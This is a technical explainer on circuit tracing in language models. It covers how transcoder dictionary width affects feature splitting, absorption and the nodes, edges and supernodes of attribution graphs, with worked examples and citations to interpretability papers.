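# How Transcoder Dictionary Width Changes Traced Circuits: Feature Splitting, Node Counts, Edges and Supernodes

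## Transcoders, replacement models and attribution graphs

Circuit tracing is a method from mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to break neural networks into parts people can understand. Researchers use it to explain why a language model produced a particular output. They break the model's computation on one prompt into small units called features, then draw a graph of how the features affect one another, from the words of the prompt to the predicted next word. They get the features by training an auxiliary network called a transcoder, and they choose its number of features, called its width, in advance. Different widths can lead to different graphs of the same model on the same prompt.

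In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) gave an 18-layer Anthropic research model the text "The National Digital Analytics Group (N". The model correctly completed the fictional organisation's acronym with "DAG". The attribution graph for this prompt has three main paths, which start at the words Digital, Analytics and Group. On each path, features that respond to the word excite features that promote its first letter in the right position, and those excite a "say DAG" feature near the output. Flipping the sign of the features for "Digital" or for "Analytics" weakened the "say DA_" features, as expected from the graph.

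The box labelled "Digital" in the diagram holds three features, each of which responds to the word in different cases and contexts. The box for "say D_" holds six features and the box for "say _A" only one. The prompt does not determine these numbers. A different transcoder for the same model might have a single feature for "digital", or ten, with different connections to the rest of the graph, and it is not obvious which parts of the diagram would stay the same.

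### Transcoders

Most language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running vector for each token, called the residual stream. In every layer, attention heads copy information between tokens, and then a small network called the MLP (multilayer perceptron) processes each token separately. The heads and the MLP both add their results to the residual stream.

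A single MLP neuron tends to respond to several unrelated things, so neurons are poor units for a graph, though they would be the natural choice. Researchers usually attribute these mixed responses to superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has neurons and so spreads each concept over many neurons.

A transcoder is a stand-in for the MLP with far more units, of which only a few are active at a time. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, gave the idea its first thorough test. Their version takes the MLP's input $x$ and computes

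$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat{y} = W_{dec}\,z + b_{dec}.$$

Each feature $i$ has an encoder direction (one row of $W_{enc}$) and a decoder direction (one column of $W_{dec}$). The encoder direction determines how strongly the feature fires, and the feature adds its decoder direction, scaled by that strength, to the output. Training minimises the squared difference between $\hat{y}$ and the true MLP output, plus a penalty on the activations $z$ that keeps most of them at zero.

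The sparse autoencoder, an older tool, finds features by reconstructing a set of activations from itself. To connect a feature before the MLP with one after it, an analyst has to go through all the neurons in between, and the connection changes with every input. A transcoder replaces the MLP's computation. Two transcoder features on the same token have a fixed connection, the dot product of the earlier feature's decoder direction with the later feature's encoder direction.

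Dunefsky and colleagues trained a separate transcoder for each layer, a design now known as the per-layer transcoder (PLT). Ameisen and colleagues use a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), whose features also have encoders in a single layer but can write to that layer's MLP output and to all later ones. With $x^\ell$ for the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and $y^\ell$ for the true MLP output there, the CLT computes

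$$a^\ell = \mathrm{JumpReLU}(W_{enc}^\ell\, x^\ell), \qquad \hat{y}^\ell = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{dec}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}.$$

JumpReLU passes a value on unchanged if it exceeds a learned threshold and otherwise sets it to zero. The loss has a reconstruction part and a sparsity part, both summed over layers:

$$L = \sum_{\ell} \lVert \hat{y}^\ell - y^\ell \rVert^2 \;+\; \lambda \sum_{\ell}\sum_{i} \tanh\!\big(c\,\lVert W_{dec,i}^\ell\rVert\, a_i^\ell\big).$$

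Here $W_{dec,i}^\ell$ is all the decoder vectors of feature $i$ concatenated, and $\lambda$ and $c$ are constants that the researcher sets. Because tanh levels off, the penalty roughly counts active features instead of adding up their strengths. The equations describe a PLT if only the decoder with $\ell' = \ell$ is kept.

The choice between PLTs and CLTs affects the shape of a graph even at the same width. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the PLT graph of Ameisen and colleagues contains a seven-step path made up entirely of Copenhagen features, each exciting the next. The CLT graph collapses them into features in layer 1. With 10 million features in either case, the average path from input to output had a length of 2.3 for the CLT and 3.7 for the PLTs. Shorter paths are easier to read, but if Copenhagen and Denmark features do reinforce each other over several layers of the language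 model, the CLT graph does not show it. CLTs also need more decoder parameters, about $L/2$ times as many as PLTs with the same number of features in a model with $L$ layers. In a joint replication report, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues compared the two designs on GPT-2 at matched parameter counts, with a width of $2^{17}$ for the transcoders and $2^{15}$ for the CLTs, and the CLTs still generally did better.

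### Width, alive features and L0

Some releases are labeled with their width per layer and others with the total over all layers, which is the per-layer width multiplied by the number of layers. For example, the company BluelightAI lists its CLTs for two small Qwen3 models at both 20,480 features per layer and about 573,000 in total, because each CLT covers 28 layers.

Some features never fire again after early training, and those that do fire on a large sample of text are called alive. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer TopK*, trained several CLTs on the 36-layer model Qwen3-8B-Base, all with 32,768 features per layer, or 1.18 million in total. They counted a feature as dead if it had not fired over about 8.2 million tokens. In their JumpReLU version, 41.2% of the features were dead, leaving roughly 694,000 alive. In their own variant, which keeps the 360 strongest features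 per token, 3.2% were dead, leaving 1.14 million alive. Comparisons of nominal width that ignore dead features can therefore be very misleading.

L0 is the average number of features active per token. For a CLT it usually covers all layers together, while PLT releases give it for each layer, so a per-layer L0 of 100 in a 26-layer model means about 2,600 active features per token. Active features are not spread evenly across layers. The 360 in Zhuo and colleagues' work average ten per layer, but layer 16 had 14.36 and layer 36 only 0.90.

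Width and L0 are separate choices, but they usually change together. For their 18-layer model, Ameisen and colleagues held the sparsity penalty constant, and L0 stayed about the same as the dictionary grew. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial Anthropic model, they raised the penalty with width to keep L0 from rising, and L0 fell. The largest dictionary had an L0 of 88 for the 18-layer model and 235 for Haiku. Differences between narrow and wide Haiku dictionaries are therefore partly due to sparsity.

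### From replacement model to graph

The most direct way to use a trained CLT is to replace the MLP outputs with its reconstructions and run the result, called the replacement model, as a language model. With the largest CLT for the 18-layer model, the replacement model's top prediction matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. The prompts were fairly hard, because the team kept only those that the original model got right with less than 80% confidence. This agreement is impressive for a substitute of this kind, but it is too low for explaining a given output, and errors in early layers compound in later ones.

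For a particular prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a local replacement model. At every layer and token position, they add back the difference between the true MLP output and its reconstruction, as a constant. They also freeze the attention patterns (how much each token draws on each other token) and the residual-stream normalisation denominators at their values from the original model's run on the prompt. The local replacement model then reproduces the original's output exactly, and its only remaining nonlinearity is each feature's activation threshold.

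A replacement model can match the original exactly on one prompt and still work differently inside. To test for this, researchers perturb both models and compare their responses. The degree of agreement is the replacement's faithfulness. Ameisen and colleagues found a cosine similarity of about 0.8 between the two responses one layer after a perturbation, and the agreement got considerably worse over further layers.

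The attribution graph represents the local replacement model. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) describe *circuit-tracer*, an open-source library that builds these graphs. The nodes are the active features at each token position, the input tokens, the candidate output tokens, and the errors. An error node represents the part of an MLP output that the transcoder missed at one layer and position. It has outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so a path traced back to it ends there unexplained. The library uses the ten most likely next tokens as output nodes, or fewer if fewer are enough to cover 95% of the probability.

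An edge measures the direct effect of a source node $s$ on a target node $t$. For two features it is the activation of the source times a weight:

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}, \qquad w_{s \to t} = \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} \big(W_{dec,s}^{\ell_s \to \ell}\big)^{T} J_{\ell}\; W_{enc,t}^{\ell_t}.$$

The sum runs over every layer the source writes to before the target reads, so for a PLT it has a single term. $J_\ell$ includes every linear path from the source's position at layer $\ell$ to the target's, through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads but not through any MLP. When the only path is the residual stream of a single token, $J_\ell$ drops out and the weight is the decoder–encoder dot product of Dunefsky and colleagues, called the virtual weight.

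Since everything between features is linear, the edges into a feature add up to its pre-activation, the value to which the threshold applies:

$$h_t = \sum_s A_{s \to t}.$$

This is exact for the CLT above, which has no bias terms. Some other transcoders, such as the CLTs in *CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026), have bias terms, and their encoder bias enters the sum as a constant.

Because attention is frozen, the graph shows what information moves from one token to another but not why the model moved it. In the acronym graph, the word "National" has almost no influence, and Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it acts mainly by shaping attention. Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026), in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*, announced graphs on the website Neuronpedia with additional nodes for attention, so far for Qwen3-1.7B.

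### Influence and pruning

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the next step is to decide which nodes matter. Direct edges to the output are a poor guide, because much of the effect of an early feature passes through later ones. Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of every edge and divide the edges into each node by their sum, so that they add up to one. With $A$ now standing for the matrix of these normalised edges, one row per target, the strengths of all paths of any length are

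$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I - A)^{-1} - I.$$

A node's influence is its entry in the output token's row of $B$, or the probability-weighted average of its entries in those rows if there are several output tokens.

As an invented example, suppose the output "DAG" receives +6 from a "say DAG" feature, −2 from an opposing feature and +2 from an error node. After normalisation these are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. Suppose also that "say DAG" gets 80% of its input from the token "Digital" and 20% from another error node, and that the opposing feature gets all its input from "Digital". The token's influence is then 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.2 = 0.68, and the error nodes account for the remaining 0.32. The graph's replacement score is also 0.68, because it is the share of influence that starts at input tokens rather than error nodes. The completeness score is more lenient and gives partial credit for each node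 whose inputs are mostly explained. The opposing feature has the same influence as the error node that contributes +2, because normalisation uses absolute values.

Pruning takes place in two steps:

1. Rank the nodes by influence and keep them from the top until they hold about 80% of the total.
2. Recompute influence on what is left, score each edge by its normalised weight times the influence of its target, and keep the top edges until they hold about 98% of the total.

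In the invented graph, the node influences sum to 1.8, and "Digital" and "say DAG" together account for 71% of that. The opposing feature and one error node tie for next place at 0.2 each. Adding either would bring the total to 82%, past the threshold, so pruning removes the opposing feature and both error nodes. In real graphs, the default settings cut the number of nodes about tenfold and the number of edges about 500-fold, while reducing completeness by about 20%. Ameisen and colleagues call their thresholds arbitrary. Hanna and colleagues use 0.8 and 0.95 in their example code.

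Influence has some experimental support. On 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues switched off every feature in turn and found that influence predicted the effect on the output better than direct edges or activation strength did. Between pairs of features, influence and the measured effect had a rank correlation of 0.72.

The rule fixes a share of influence, so the number of nodes needed to reach 80% depends on how finely the dictionary divides the computation among features. A wider dictionary tends to replace a broad feature with several narrow ones. Analysts group such features by hand into supernodes, which are sets of nodes that they treat as one because the nodes play the same role on the prompt, like the three features for "Digital".

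### The widths in use

Ameisen and colleagues trained CLTs with 300,000 to 10 million features in total for their 18-layer model and 300,000 to 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku. Public dictionaries are mostly smaller. The broadest public collection is Gemma Scope 2, which Google DeepMind (2025) released in December for its open Gemma 3 models. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) lists PLTs of two widths for every layer of all five model sizes, but CLTs only for the two smallest models. Neuronpedia's *Qwen3-4B* (2025) page offers PLTs for tracing that model online.

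| Transcoders | Language model | Type | Width per layer | Total width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ameisen and colleagues | 18-layer research model | CLT | 18K to 590K | 300K to 10M |
| Ameisen and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Haiku | CLT | not public | 300K to 30M |
| Hanna and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B | CLT | just under 100K | 2.5M |
| Neuronpedia | Qwen3-4B | PLT | 164K | 5.9M |
| McDougall and colleagues | Gemma 3, 270M to 27B | PLT | 16K or 256K | 0.3M to 16M |
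| McDougall and colleagues | Gemma 3, 270M and 1B | CLT | varies | 256K or 512K |
| BluelightAI | Qwen3 0.6B and 1.7B | CLT | 20K | 573K |
| Draye and colleagues | Llama 3.2 1B | CLT | 66K | 1.05M |
| Zhuo and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | CLT | 33K | 1.18M |

Larger models do not always have larger dictionaries. The CLT for Qwen3-8B, from November 2026, has a fifth as many features as the PLTs for Qwen3-4B.

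Most of these sets come in a single width, so they can't be used to compare widths on one model. Gemma Scope 2 is the main exception, with PLTs at every layer that span a sixteenfold range of widths. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) has the widest recent sweep, from 32,000 to 1 million features, but it covers only layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B. A full attribution graph needs a transcoder at every layer, so this sweep can show how the features change with width but not how the circuit does.

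## Why features split when the dictionary grows

*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., Anthropic, 2023) first described feature splitting, in which a wider dictionary replaces broad features with narrower ones. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) gives a simple example from Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. One feature fires on tokens that start with a lowercase "l" and another on tokens that start with a capital "L". A narrower dictionary might have a single feature for both.

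Most research on splitting uses sparse autoencoders. The reasons for splitting should also apply to transcoders, because both kinds of dictionary minimise reconstruction error plus a sparsity penalty.

### The training incentive

Suppose the vector to be reconstructed is $p+q_1$ half the time and $p+q_2$ the other half. The shared part $p$ has length 1, the variable parts $q_1$ and $q_2$ have length 0.5, and all three are perpendicular to each other. In the case above, $p$ would stand for the letter L, and $q_1$ and $q_2$ for lower and upper case. Each active feature adds a penalty of $\lambda$ to the loss.

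| Dictionary | Decoder directions | Squared error | L0 | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One broad feature | $p+\tfrac12(q_1+q_2)$ | 0.125 | 1 | $0.125+\lambda$ |
| Two split features | $p+q_1$ and $p+q_2$ | 0 | 1 | $\lambda$ |
| A parent and two children | $p$, $q_1$ and $q_2$ | 0 | 2 | $2\lambda$ |

The best single feature writes the average of the two inputs. Its error on each input is $\tfrac12(q_1-q_2)$, whose squared length is (0.25 + 0.25)/4 = 0.125. Two split features remove this error without raising L0. The parent and children also remove it, and they match how the data was generated most closely, but they need two active features on every input. The split therefore has the lowest loss for any positive $\lambda$, and a dictionary with room for three features would reach a lower loss by using the third for something other than a parent.

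The split is also favored when the penalty doesn't count active features. If the penalty sums each activation times its decoder length, it is 1.12 per input for the split and 1.5 for the parent with its child. The CLT's tanh penalty gives the same ranking. TopK dictionaries have no sparsity penalty and instead fix the number of active features per token, so the split frees a place for another feature.

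The broad feature isn't an accurate description either. On the input $p+q_1$ it also writes half of $q_2$, which is absent. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) calls this merging of correlated components hedging and reports that it gets stronger as the dictionary narrows. So a narrow dictionary is a poor standard for judging the features of a wide one.

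Width affects splitting because a feature used to split one component of the data could instead represent another. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, treat training as an allocation problem. Each component has a frequency and a loss that falls as it receives more features, and the optimal dictionary minimises the frequency-weighted sum of these losses. If every component is a single direction that is either on or off, a dictionary of $N$ features covers the $N$ most frequent components. Michaud and colleagues note that this agrees with *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024), which found that autoencoders for Claude 3 Sonnet learned concepts roughly in order of frequency.

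Components with variants complicate this order. If inputs of the form $p+q_1$ or $p+q_2$ make up a share $f$ of all tokens, a second feature for them lowers the average loss by $0.125f$. A feature for a new component of length 1 and frequency $g$ lowers it by $g(1-\lambda)$. If $f$ is 1% and $\lambda$ is small, splitting lowers the loss more once the most frequent uncovered component occurs less than about once in 800 tokens. A narrow dictionary still has components above that frequency left to cover, but a wide one may already cover them all.

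The incentive can reverse if several children occur on the same token. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, analyse a token with $k$ active children, each made of the parent direction plus its own perpendicular part of length $\alpha$. One feature per child costs $k\lambda$ and leaves no error. A single parent feature costs only $\lambda$ but leaves an error of $k\alpha^2$. The parent is cheaper when

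$$\lambda \ge \alpha^2\,\frac{k}{k-1}.$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$, as in the example above, the parent has the lower loss once $\lambda$ reaches 0.5 if two children are active at the same time, or 0.33 if four are. If only one child is active at a time, the parent's loss is never lower. Losses calculated directly on synthetic data agreed with the formula to within 5.3% in all 30 settings, though this mostly confirms the algebra. Trained TopK autoencoders are a better test, and they matched the predicted crossover in 12 of 16 settings. In the other four, all with 16 children per family, the dictionaries kept a parent feature alongside features for the children's own parts. Splitting should therefore be most common among variants that never occur together, such as the uppercase and lowercase forms of a letter.

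### Absorption

A parent disappears entirely only if its children cover everything it used to cover. If only a few of them have their own features, the parent survives but goes silent on some inputs, because the children now do its work there. This is feature absorption. (Zhang and colleagues use the word for the opposite, a parent that replaces its children.)

Let $a_i$ be the decoder direction of the parent and $a_j$ that of the child, with activations $z_i$ and $z_j$. For any number $c$,

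$$z_i a_i + z_j a_j = (z_i + c\,z_j)\,a_i + z_j\,(a_j - c\,a_i).$$

The two sides are the same vector, so reconstruction error cannot distinguish between the two ways of writing it. With $c=-1$ the right side becomes

$$(z_i - z_j)\,a_i + z_j\,(a_j + a_i).$$

Suppose the child fires only where the parent does, and with the same activation. Wherever the child fires, $z_i - z_j$ is zero, so the parent is inactive and the child writes both directions. Everywhere else $z_j$ is zero and the parent fires as before. The output is unchanged, but L0 drops from 2 to 1 on the shared inputs. This kind of splitting happens when all the children absorb the parent at once. In the worked example, $p$ then never fires, which leaves only the two split features, $p+q_1$ and $p+q_2$.

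Chanin and colleagues proved a version of this for an autoencoder that can actually compute the new activations. They subtract $\delta$ times the child's direction from the parent's encoder and add $\delta$ times the parent's direction to the child's decoder, so $\delta$ corresponds to $-c$. If parent and child occur together with probability $p_{11}$ and the parent occurs alone with probability $p_{10}$, the expected sum of activations is

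$$p_{11}(2-\delta)+p_{10},$$

which falls steadily as $\delta$ goes from 0 to 1. A penalty on L0 gives no such gradual reward, since the parent stays active until $\delta$ reaches 1.

Shi and colleagues caution that the proof only compares solutions within one family, which has perpendicular directions, equal strengths and decoders of unequal length, so it doesn't show that the best possible dictionary absorbs. Within that family, absorption lowers the sparsity penalty on a shared input from 2 to 1.41 even when each activation is weighted by its decoder's length.

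Training experiments also support this. Chanin and colleagues trained a four-feature autoencoder on synthetic vectors built from four perpendicular components. When the components occurred independently, the autoencoder recovered all four. When one component (the child) could occur only with another (the parent), the parent's feature did not activate on inputs containing both, and the child's decoder included the parent's direction. The autoencoder still recovered the two independent components.

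When activations vary in strength, as real ones do, the cancellation is incomplete. Another toy experiment varied the parent's strength. When parent and child both had strength 1, the parent's feature still fired at 0.22, as a small correction, but when the parent's strength fell to 0.75, its feature was silent. Partial absorption like this is harder to notice because the parent's feature still fires, but too weakly.

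### Measuring absorption

To study real dictionaries, Chanin and colleagues used a task with known answers, naming the first letter of a word. They examined residual-stream autoencoders with 16,000 and 65,000 features from Gemma Scope, the predecessor of Gemma Scope 2. For each letter, they also trained a linear probe, a simple classifier on the model's activations, as the reference.

One feature in layer 3 seemed to detect tokens that start with S, with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.81. It did not fire on the word "short". Instead, a feature for "short" in its various spellings fired. The "short" feature's decoder had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe's S direction, about a fifth of the main S feature's similarity. But it fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount along that direction. Switching it off reduced the correct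 letter's lead over the average wrong letter by more than 6 logits, while no other feature had an effect above 0.5. After the S direction was removed from the "short" feature, switching it off had no significant effect. This is convincing evidence that the "short" feature supplied the spelling information in place of the main S feature, at least for this word.

The general measure works as follows:

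1. Find the features that best predict the letter together. Add a feature to the set only if it improves the F1 score by more than 0.03, so that ordinary splits such as "l" and "L" don't count as absorption.
2. Collect the tokens that the probe classifies correctly but on which none of these features fires.
3. Estimate the effect of switching off each active feature on these tokens. Count an absorption if the feature with the largest effect points at least slightly in the probe's direction (a cosine above 0.025) and its effect exceeds the next one by at least 1.
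4. Divide the count by the number of tokens that the probe got right.

Average rates reached about 35% and were higher for wider and for sparser dictionaries. Both effects matter for the Claude 3.5 Haiku dictionaries, where the sparsity penalty rose with width.

The rates are rough. Chanin and colleagues chose the thresholds by inspecting examples and didn't estimate the measure's false-positive rate. They expect the measure to undercount, because it ignores parents that fire weakly and cases where several children together take the parent's place. It also stops working after layer 17, when attention has moved the letter information to another token. Above all, the rates come from spelling, a single task with an unusually clear hierarchy, and could be quite different for other concepts.

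*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) removed some of these limits by measuring absorption in all layers and including partial absorption and absorption by several features. It tested more than 200 autoencoders of seven designs. From 4,000 to 65,000 features, absorption worsened only slightly for Matryoshka autoencoders and more for the other six designs. A later section covers Matryoshka autoencoders, which contain nested dictionaries of increasing size (*Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, 2025). The comparison has one run per dictionary and still relies on first letters, but the same trend across six designs makes it unlikely that a particular sparsity rule causes absorption.

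### Tiling a continuous family

Splitting by upper and lower case ends when each case has its own feature, but splitting has no natural endpoint for some concepts. A model represents such a concept with a continuous family of directions, called a feature manifold, which a dictionary can cover with any number of features. For example, language models represent days of the week and months of the year as points around a circle.

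Take points spread evenly around a circle of radius 1, and let each of $n$ features cover an equal arc, so that only one fires at a time. If it fires with the best possible strength, the mean squared error is

$$\frac12 - \frac{n}{4\pi}\,\sin\frac{2\pi}{n}.$$

This gives an error of 0.18 for 4 features, 0.05 for 8 and 0.006 for 24, so each doubling cuts the error to about a quarter. Four features can also reconstruct the circle exactly, with one for each direction of the two axes and two active at a time. But with $\lambda = 0.1$, this exact solution has a loss of 0.2, while eight features that fire one at a time have a loss of 0.15, so the sparsity penalty again favors the finer division.

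Michaud and colleagues trained autoencoders with an L1 penalty (on the sum of activations) on such a circle, and the loss kept falling until there were dozens of features. They worry that a very wide dictionary might use its capacity on a few common manifolds. In their model, the $i$-th most common component has a frequency proportional to $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, and the loss on a manifold falls as $n^{-\beta}$ with $n$ features. If $\beta$ is smaller than $\alpha$, the manifolds absorb a growing share of the new features. In a simulation with only one such manifold, a dictionary of 100 million features found just 3 million distinct components.

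The strongest objection is that, in the same paper, the loss stopped improving at about two features per dimension, as in the exact solution above, when the points also varied in distance from the centre (between 0.5 and 2). A likely reason is that a feature with a linear encoder and a fixed threshold fires on everything beyond a straight line, so it can't select a narrow range of angles at every distance. To catch any points at distance 0.5, the line must pass within 0.5 of the centre, and the feature then also fires on points at distance 2 that lie up to about 75 degrees to either side. Real activations also vary in strength, which is their distance from the centre, so tiling may stop early in practice.

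Moderate tiling looks common in real dictionaries, while runaway tiling remains a theoretical possibility. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) reports that features tile manifolds, with each feature responding to a limited region. For the days of the week, TopK features divided the space by angle, and features trained with an L1 penalty divided it along straight lines. TopK features compete for a fixed number of places, which may let them avoid the limit of a fixed threshold. Michaud and colleagues looked for very fine tiling in Gemma Scope, where it should appear as nearly identical neighbouring decoder directions, but found few such pairs. Some dictionaries had 10 to 100 features with a cosine similarity above 0.97 to their nearest neighbour, and in the dictionary they examined more closely, those neighbours were all dead. But on a circle, a similarity of 0.97 corresponds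 to about 26 features, so this test would have missed a tiling by a dozen.

### Splits without finer structure

A split doesn't have to reflect any distinction in the language model. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, studied how GPT-2 Small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to". The model tracks which of the two names comes first, a variable with only two possible values. Autoencoders trained on these sentences divided this variable among ten or more features. The features had no recognisable meaning, and each fired on a small set of sentences that hardly overlapped with the others.

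A supervised dictionary, built by averaging the activations for each value, could switch the position by swapping one feature for another, so a two-valued description works for controlling the model. Similar split features appeared more often than chance would predict with other random seeds and other training data, which suggests that overfitting isn't the whole explanation.

Makelov and colleagues reproduced the effect with artificial data made of two clusters with random noise around them. A dictionary of 1,000 randomly chosen features had a lower loss than the ideal dictionary of two at every penalty weight they tested up to about 7, because the extra features can fit some of the noise around each cluster. The result holds with unlimited data, so a bigger training set would not remove this advantage. Splitting alone therefore doesn't show that the language model makes the distinction,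 though clear labels on the split features are useful evidence.

### Splitting in a dictionary for circuit tracing

The most direct evidence of feature splitting in circuit tracing comes from Ameisen and colleagues, who wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the word "during" and checked which CLT features fired on them. No feature fired on all twelve, as a true "say during" feature would, and features appeared to become less general as the CLT grew.

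The test is small, and the report gives no figures for the change with width. The test also doesn't isolate the effect of width, because L0, the number of features active per token, fell in the larger Haiku dictionaries. Each feature should therefore fire on fewer prompts even if none has split. The finding that no feature was general is firmer. An analyst who finds a "say during" feature in one graph can't expect to find it in the next, even with the same transcoder.

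This is splitting by input context, where the children promote the same word but fire in different situations, such as before the name of a war or before "the summer". In the worked example's terms, $p$ is the part of the MLP output that promotes "during", and the $q$ parts are whatever else the MLP writes in each context. A transcoder can also split this way because its encoder reads the MLP's input. If no single direction there separates all the "during" contexts from other text, one feature can't detect them all, even if the required output is identical.

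Transcoder features can also be compared with single MLP neurons, which don't change with dictionary width. Some features read and write almost the same directions as one neuron. In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, Shabalin and Piotrowski found that such a feature typically fires about a third as often as its neuron, on a subset of the neuron's contexts. Other features may cover the remaining contexts, as splitting would predict, but a high activation threshold could also explain part of the difference in firing rate.

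Features can also split by output token, so that each child promotes only some of the tokens that the broad feature promotes. For example, a narrow dictionary might have one feature for acronyms that begin with D, while a wider one has separate features for "DAG" and "DAM". These children have clearly different decoder directions, whereas the children in the "during" case can have nearly the same one. The twelve prompts all have the same answer, so they can't be used to measure splitting by output token. One could instead take prompts whose answers belong to one family, such as the seven days of the week, and count how many features promote only one of the answers at several widths.

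## Which features stay the same across widths

To compare the number of features for each weekday across widths, an analyst has to know which features in one dictionary correspond to which in another. The usual test is the cosine similarity of their decoder directions, often with a cutoff of 0.7. That is far above chance, since random directions in a space with hundreds of dimensions have a similarity close to zero. But it is a loose standard, because two directions that just meet it are about 46 degrees apart, and about half of each one's squared length is perpendicular to the other. Some studies also correlate the two features' activations over a large sample of text.

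Matching features across widths in attribution graphs requires comparing more than their decoders, because a feature's incoming edges depend on its encoder. Two features with the same decoder can therefore have quite different places in a graph. Most of the evidence comes from comparing only the decoders of sparse autoencoders.

### Stitching two dictionaries together

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, developed a test of what a wider dictionary adds. They used eight sparse autoencoders for the residual stream at layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, with 768 to 98,304 features, and two from Gemma Scope for Gemma 2 2B, with 16,384 and 32,768 features.

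An autoencoder's output is a sum of its features' contributions, so researchers can add a feature from the wider dictionary to the narrower one and measure the change in reconstruction error. This is called stitching. If the error falls, the feature carries information that the narrower dictionary lacked, and Leask and colleagues call it a novel feature. If the error rises, the narrower dictionary already represented this information and the sum now contains it twice. They call this a reconstruction feature, and it can be added only as a replacement for old features.

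Testing every combination would take far too long, so Leask and colleagues sort the features by their highest decoder similarity to any feature of the narrower dictionary. In GPT-2, a feature below 0.7 counts as novel. This cutoff makes sense in a simple case. Suppose the correct contribution is a vector $v$, and an old feature whose cosine with $v$ is $c$ supplies the best approximation along its own direction. The squared error is $(1-c^2)\lVert v\rVert^2$. If a new feature that writes $v$ exactly is added, the old contribution becomes the error, and the squared error is $c^2\lVert v\rVert^2$. The addition helps only if $c^2<\tfrac12$, so $c$ must be below about 0.71. Real activations are messier, and the cutoff for the Gemma dictionaries is 0.4.

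By the same calculation, if a parent has many children and each child's own part is longer than the part they all share, the children's similarity to the parent is below 0.71. Stitching then classifies them as novel, even though the parent already fired on the same inputs. Some of the "novel" features may therefore be ordinary splits.

Of the 1,536 features in the second-narrowest GPT-2 dictionary, 657 have no close counterpart among the 768 in the narrowest. One of them responds to the phrase "make sure", and its nearest neighbours in the narrower dictionary have a similarity of about 0.3. The narrower dictionary's mean squared error is 0.59 higher on inputs where this feature fires than on other inputs, while the wider dictionary's is 0.29 higher. The 657 features show a similar pattern on average. The other 879 features represent what at most 768 features represented before, so this doubling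 seems to have added features mostly by capturing new information, and much less by splitting existing features.

Leask and colleagues then moved from 768 to 12,288 features in four doublings. At each doubling, they added the novel features and then replaced groups of old features with their reconstruction counterparts. Both steps lowered the error on average, but the additions raised L0 while the swaps lowered it, as expected from the incentive to split. All eight GPT-2 dictionaries had the same sparsity penalty, and from 3,072 features upward, L0 stayed between 42 and 44 while the error fell by 40%. The GPT-2 dictionaries therefore separate width from L0 much better than the Claude 3.5 Haiku dictionaries do.

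The matches did not form a tree, because some wide features were similar to several narrow ones. Leask and colleagues suggest that these wide features are combinations. For example, a narrow dictionary could describe coloured shapes with three colour features and three shape features, two of them active at a time. A wider dictionary could use nine features, such as "blue square", with only one active at a time. The "blue square" feature would be similar to both "blue" and "square" but the same as neither. A second autoencoder, trained on the decoder directions of a wide dictionary and described in a later section, supports this interpretation.

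Leask and colleagues conclude that no single width gives a complete and unique list of indivisible features, and advise researchers to try several widths and choose the one that suits the task.

### The recovery principle

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) are more optimistic in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They assume that a model builds its activations from a fixed list of true features, called atoms, with at most $K$ present on any input. From this they prove a "recovery principle", which says that a dictionary recovers more atoms as it grows, starting with the most common. A feature for a common atom should therefore reappear at every larger width.

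The guarantee has a condition. Let $p_i$ be the share of inputs on which atom $i$ occurs, and let $T(m)$ be the sum of these shares over all atoms except the $m$ most common. A dictionary of width $m$ recovers atom $i$ if

$$p_i \ge C\,T(m),$$

where $C$ is a constant that does not depend on the width. In plain words, an atom must be common compared with everything the dictionary has no room for, taken together. The proof also assumes that the dictionary may use $K$ features at a time, that training brings the error within a constant factor of the lowest possible one, and that no atom occurs only together with another. A second theorem relaxes the last assumption for parents and children. It implies that a large enough dictionary has a feature that fires when the parent is present and one for each child.

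If atom $i$ has a frequency proportional to $1/i^2$, then $T(m)$ is roughly proportional to $1/m$, and the theorem covers a number of atoms proportional to $\sqrt{m}$. A dictionary four times as wide has twice as many guaranteed features, but they make up half as large a share of it. So even if the theory is right, most features of a very wide dictionary could differ from those in dictionaries of neighbouring widths. In simulations, trained autoencoders recovered far more atoms than the theorem guarantees, so the bound is probably loose.

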